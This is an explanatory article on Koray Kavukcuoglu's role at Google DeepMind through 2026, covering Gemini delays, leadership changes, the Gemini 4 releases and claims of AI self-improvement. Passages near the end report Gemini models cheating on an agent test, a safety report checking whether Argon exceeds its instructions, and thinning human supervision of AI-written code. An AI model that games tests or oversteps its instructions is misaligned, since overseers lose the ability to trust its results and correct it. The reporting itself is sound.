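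Faster releases helped Google recover its position. The Gemini app had about 750 million monthly users by the end of 2025, nearly twice as many as in the middle of the year. The pace seems to have strained staff, however. Hassabis said that colleagues with careers of 20 or 30 years were calling the competition "the most intense environment they've ever seen", which is consistent with the fatigue that Bloomberg had reported two years earlier.

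Defenders also point out that research now reaches far more people. Albergotti (2026) reported in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* that the laboratory's work touched nearly everything Google made. Google Maps, for example, was using Genie, a model that generates explorable scenes, to improve Street View. Hassabis also regards some consumer products as steps in the research. Gemini Omni lets people alter their videos by describing the change they want. To do this well, a model has to learn how the physical world behaves, which he considers essential for AGI.

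AlphaFold, however, reached its users without a Google product. More than two million researchers in 190 countries have used AlphaFold2, according to Sherwood News. Products are a good way to spread improvements in a general model, but open publication can work just as well for a specialised scientific tool.

### Kavukcuoglu's part in these decisions

Of these decisions, sources link Kavukcuoglu by name only to his June 2025 appointment and the work he did in that post. Pichai announced both 2024 reorganisations without mentioning him. The lawmakers addressed their letter to Hassabis, and Kohli spoke for the laboratory about AlphaFold. Reports on the publishing rules attribute them to DeepMind's management in general. As CTO, Kavukcuoglu probably had a say in some of these matters, particularly the timing of Gemini releases, but nobody has reported what he recommended.

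His day-to-day influence is better documented. In 2025 The Information, a technology news site, interviewed nine current and former Google employees who had worked with him directly. It called him the company's "chief AI fixer" and said that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, messaged him when Brin wanted a team to get more chips, a researcher hired or an employee moved. Kavukcuoglu also had to manage the laboratory's large egos and stop Meta from poaching its staff.

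Decisions about chips and people determine in practice how much research a laboratory can do, so this was real power over the balance between research and products. But the examples concern Brin's requests and don't show which projects Kavukcuoglu himself would have favoured. In the November 2025 podcast, he said the biggest risk to Gemini was running out of innovation.

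## Missed deadlines, promotion and Gemini 4 in 2026

In May 2026, at its annual developer conference, Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised to release it the following month. The model was meant to compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models. Google missed the June date and then another in mid-July, during Kavukcuoglu's last months as CTO. By early August it had released three smaller models from its Flash line and said it was already training Gemini 4, but Gemini 3.5 Pro still wasn't out.

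### Why Gemini 3.5 Pro was late

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the delays came from a failure to prioritise coding. One traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while rivals worked on coding and agents. "They dropped the ball a little bit," the engineer said, adding that a company has already lost months by the time it notices such a gap.

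The gap mattered beyond programming. Anthropic built Cowork, which organises files and drafts documents for people who don't write code, on the same technology as its programming tool Claude Code. Agents often do office work by writing and running small programs, so a model that codes poorly will also do poorly at many other long tasks.

Google's spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve at coding and agents, and said its teams were focused on this and Gemini 3.5 Pro was in testing. Some company sources partly blamed low morale for the delay, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. One of Nolan's engineers, who had long been working 60-hour weeks to catch up, said people burn out under such constant pressure.

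Pichai had made Kavukcuoglu chief AI architect the same summer the neglect supposedly began. As both architect and CTO, he had more formal responsibility than almost anyone for what Gemini could do and which products used it. But none of the engineers Nolan quoted blamed him by name, and nobody has reported who set the priorities. Google also hadn't neglected coding entirely, since it promoted Gemini 3 that November partly on its coding ability.

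### Departures and the Pentagon contract

In a single week in June, Shazeer left for OpenAI and John Jumper announced his move to Anthropic. Less than two years earlier, Google had paid billions of dollars to hire Shazeer and his team back from their start-up. Employees gave Nolan several reasons for the departures that year, including aggressive offers from rivals, frustration at being behind, and the chance to get shares in a company before it went public. Google had offered some staff large bonuses to stay. Its spokesperson replied that people in the industry regularly change employers.

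Some staff also objected to the company's military work. In April, Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, citing autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others made similar deals, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on those two uses.

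Alex Turner, a member of the laboratory's safety team, resigned over the contract in June. In May a group of London staff had started the first formal attempt to unionise a leading AI laboratory. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, the British conciliation service. Kavukcuoglu doesn't appear in Nolan's account of the dispute.

### The promotion of 5 August

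On 5 August Pichai announced that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and that Kavukcuoglu would run the laboratory. Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini model development, frontier AI research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. He remained chief AI architect but now reported only to Pichai.

The same day, Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le left to found Discovery Loop, a Google-backed company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*, by Reuters' Cai, reported that Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer had led Gemini together until recently. Kavukcuoglu therefore took over the programme just after it lost all three of its technical leaders. Google said the founders' departure and Hassabis's move were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's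 AI leadership shuffle*. Alphabet's shares fell 4% to 5%.

Kavukcuoglu told staff that the laboratory's mission hadn't changed and that his main concern was a clear path to delivering the planned Gemini models on the way to AGI. "We must operate with absolute intention and velocity," he wrote in a memo quoted by Axios.

His title was senior vice president, and the laboratory no longer had a chief executive. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis explained this in the memos Google published. Some employees took it as a sign that the laboratory was losing influence within Google, and Nolan's engineers thought the parent company was partly absorbing it.

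The title was less of a change for Kavukcuoglu himself, because Pichai had made him a senior vice president in 2025. It matches the rank of James Manyika, who took charge of Google Research in 2023. The simplest explanation is that Google now treats the laboratory more like its other divisions. That supports the employees' reading, although Google told Nolan that the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

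### Why Hassabis stepped back

In his memo, Hassabis wrote that AGI felt close and that he wanted time to influence how it turned out. He also planned to do more at Isomorphic Labs, which he still leads. Pichai said the two had been discussing such a role for a long time. The memos are good evidence of Hassabis's plans, but companies rarely describe what went wrong when they announce a leadership change.

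Semafor reported that Hassabis had spent a year withdrawing from daily management and handing Gemini and consumer AI to Kavukcuoglu, according to The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California*. Hassabis himself wrote that Gemini had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads "for a while". A source told Axios that Kavukcuoglu had been more formally involved than Hassabis in recent releases, and another told Cai that Kavukcuoglu had worked more directly with Google Cloud, the division that sells Gemini to businesses. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, likewise described the announcement as formalising a shift that had already happened.

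One engineer told Nolan they had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View. Apart from that complaint, there is strong evidence that he had handed over much of the work before August.

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson offered a less friendly explanation. According to The Next Web's summary, she wrote that people close to the laboratory suspected a falling-out among the leaders in which Kavukcuoglu had outmanoeuvred Hassabis. The Next Web called this "informed speculation" and said Google hadn't responded to it. Axios's source said Kavukcuoglu had handled the company's internal politics well, but that does not show that he pushed Hassabis out. Hassabis wrote that he had "total confidence" in Kavukcuoglu, which is weak evidence against a quarrel because he was unlikely to announce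 one to the whole staff.

The late model may also have affected the timing, though this is an inference from the dates. A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google usually responds with a huge reorganisation when something performs badly. Google didn't attribute the change to delays, and Alphabet gave no details of what prompted it.

### London and California

The Next Web described the change as a transfer of Google's AI leadership from London to California. Three of the engineers who spoke to Nolan agreed that power was moving. Google denied it, saying that Hassabis and much of the laboratory's leadership would stay in London.

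Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Gemini, works in Mountain View and reports to a chief executive based there, whereas his predecessor ran the laboratory from London. Kavukcuoglu moved to Mountain View in 2025 to be nearer to the company's leaders, especially Sergey Brin, according to Morris (2026), in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, a Financial Times interview that the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic. Day-to-day authority over Gemini has therefore moved to California, even if Google describes the change differently.

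It is less clear that London has lost its research. The reports don't give figures for how many staff, chips or projects have moved, and a laboratory can keep most of its researchers in one city while its head works in another. The engineers may be right that research is steadily leaving London, but so far the evidence is mainly reporting lines and their own impressions.

### The release of Gemini 4

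Google kept updating Flash about every three weeks, but on 19 September it still had no new Pro model, according to TMTPost's *Gemini 4 Pro疑似泄露，“AI减速”又成空话*. Eleven days later, Kavukcuoglu announced the first Gemini 4 model in a post he signed, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). He presented it as a model for coding, office work and defence against cyberattacks, so Google was now putting first the ability that its engineers said it had neglected. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu made it available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

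Gemini 4 Carbon followed at the end of October, at first only for selected partners. O'Shei (2026) explained in *Gemini 4 Carbon pairs automated patching with exploits* that Google limited access because of the model's skill at computer security. The surest way to confirm that a program has a flaw is to write an attack that exploits it, so a model that can check its own findings can also break into systems. In Google's tests, Carbon found 88.2% of the flaws in one benchmark, scored 54.8% on another that involved exploiting them, and automatically repaired 71% in a third. Google also reported that Carbon made half as many unsupported claims as Argon and that its successful attempts to cheat on one test of agents fell to zero. O'Shei cautioned that such results still had to hold up in everyday use. Google charged the same for Carbon as for Argon, $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million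 output tokens.

Two more models, Hydrogen and Neon, completed the set by 18 November. The four balance speed and in-depth research differently. Kavukcuoglu told Morris that he was most optimistic about Neon, a mid-range model with a moderate price and good performance. He said it had set daily records for use in the Gemini app and Antigravity, but he declined to give user numbers or market share.

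Google rose sharply in the rankings. In August its best released model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories on the intelligence index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. That made Google sixth or seventh among developers. By late November, Morris described Google as competing with Anthropic for the top of the industry's rankings.

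Part of this rise came from releasing a large model. The August comparison matched a small, cheap Google model against rivals' flagship models because Gemini 3.5 Pro was late. Google's research was probably never as far behind as the ranking implied, though customers could only use what the company had released.

The recovery pleased the Gemini researchers. In August the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Gemini was finished and that Google DeepMind was no longer a leading lab. Researchers told Morris they had pinned the report up at their desks as motivation.

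Kavukcuoglu told Morris that there had been no sudden change, and that the laboratory had identified the necessary investments and made the right bets six or seven months earlier, which had then succeeded one by one. Those decisions would date from April or May 2026, when Hassabis was still chief executive, Kavukcuoglu was CTO, and Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer were still at Google. By his account, then, the August reorganisation did not produce Gemini 4. He deserves some of the credit as CTO, but so do several people who left before its release. The laboratory's performance without them can be judged only from models planned after August.

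### Self-improvement and human oversight

Kavukcuoglu also told Morris that self-improvement had contributed to the recent jump in ability and the faster releases. Recursive self-improvement means using AI systems to help design, train and debug their successors, so that each generation speeds up work on the next. This gives a laboratory another reason to care about coding, because a model that programs badly is of little help in building the next one.

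Google had a financial reason to emphasise the idea. In August Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, called self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's record spending, according to Efrati's *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On 'RSI'*. In October Alphabet lost half a trillion dollars of market value in a day when investors reacted badly to its plan to spend $205 billion that year. A claim that AI was already speeding up its own development was good news for those investors. The claim could still be true, but it needs evidence beyond Kavukcuoglu's word.

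Some of the information comes from the 217-page safety report on Argon. AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI appears to have produced at least about three-quarters of the code in 91% of changes in September, up from 44% in April, though the newspaper's wording is imprecise. About 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

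These figures show that programmers at the laboratory quickly changed how they worked, but not how much faster the laboratory became. A count of changes gives a one-line correction the same weight as a new training system, and the share of code that AI writes doesn't show who decided what to build or how long people spent checking the code.

In fact, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Its second finding was that AI was automating some parts of the work, "but humans remain involved". This seems to contradict Kavukcuoglu, but a large gain in one part of a job can have a modest effect on the whole. Suppose that coding takes up a share p of the time needed to develop a model, and AI makes coding s times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

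1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes 40% of the time and AI makes it five times faster, the project goes only about 1.5 times faster. Even instant coding would make it less than 1.7 times faster, because researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for chips and run the training. These figures are illustrative, since the actual share of time Google spends on coding and the speedup from AI aren't known. Self-improvement could still help Google release models sooner, but people and computing power would limit the overall pace.

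Timing may also explain some of the difference. The report assessed Argon, the first of the four models, and Kavukcuoglu spoke after the other three had come out. AI's share of the coding was rising so quickly that an assessment could go out of date within months. Still, the report is the more careful source on this question, and it supports a narrower claim than the one he made to Morris.

Kavukcuoglu said that Google would not give up human supervision entirely, because it might lose control of a superintelligent system. That would still allow far less supervision than there is today. Already, about 12% of code changes apparently go through without repeated human guidance. The repeated guidance given to the other 88% is only partly reassuring, because an engineer can prompt a model several times and approve the result without fully understanding it.

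The safety report covers other protections, including systems that monitor the models, tests by outside organisations and an assessment of whether Argon cheats or exceeds its instructions. Google published it in October, the month Argon became widely available, whereas it published the first safety information on Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing that model. Such checks will matter more as the models improve, because engineers who rely on AI to write nearly all their code will find it harder to review it all themselves.
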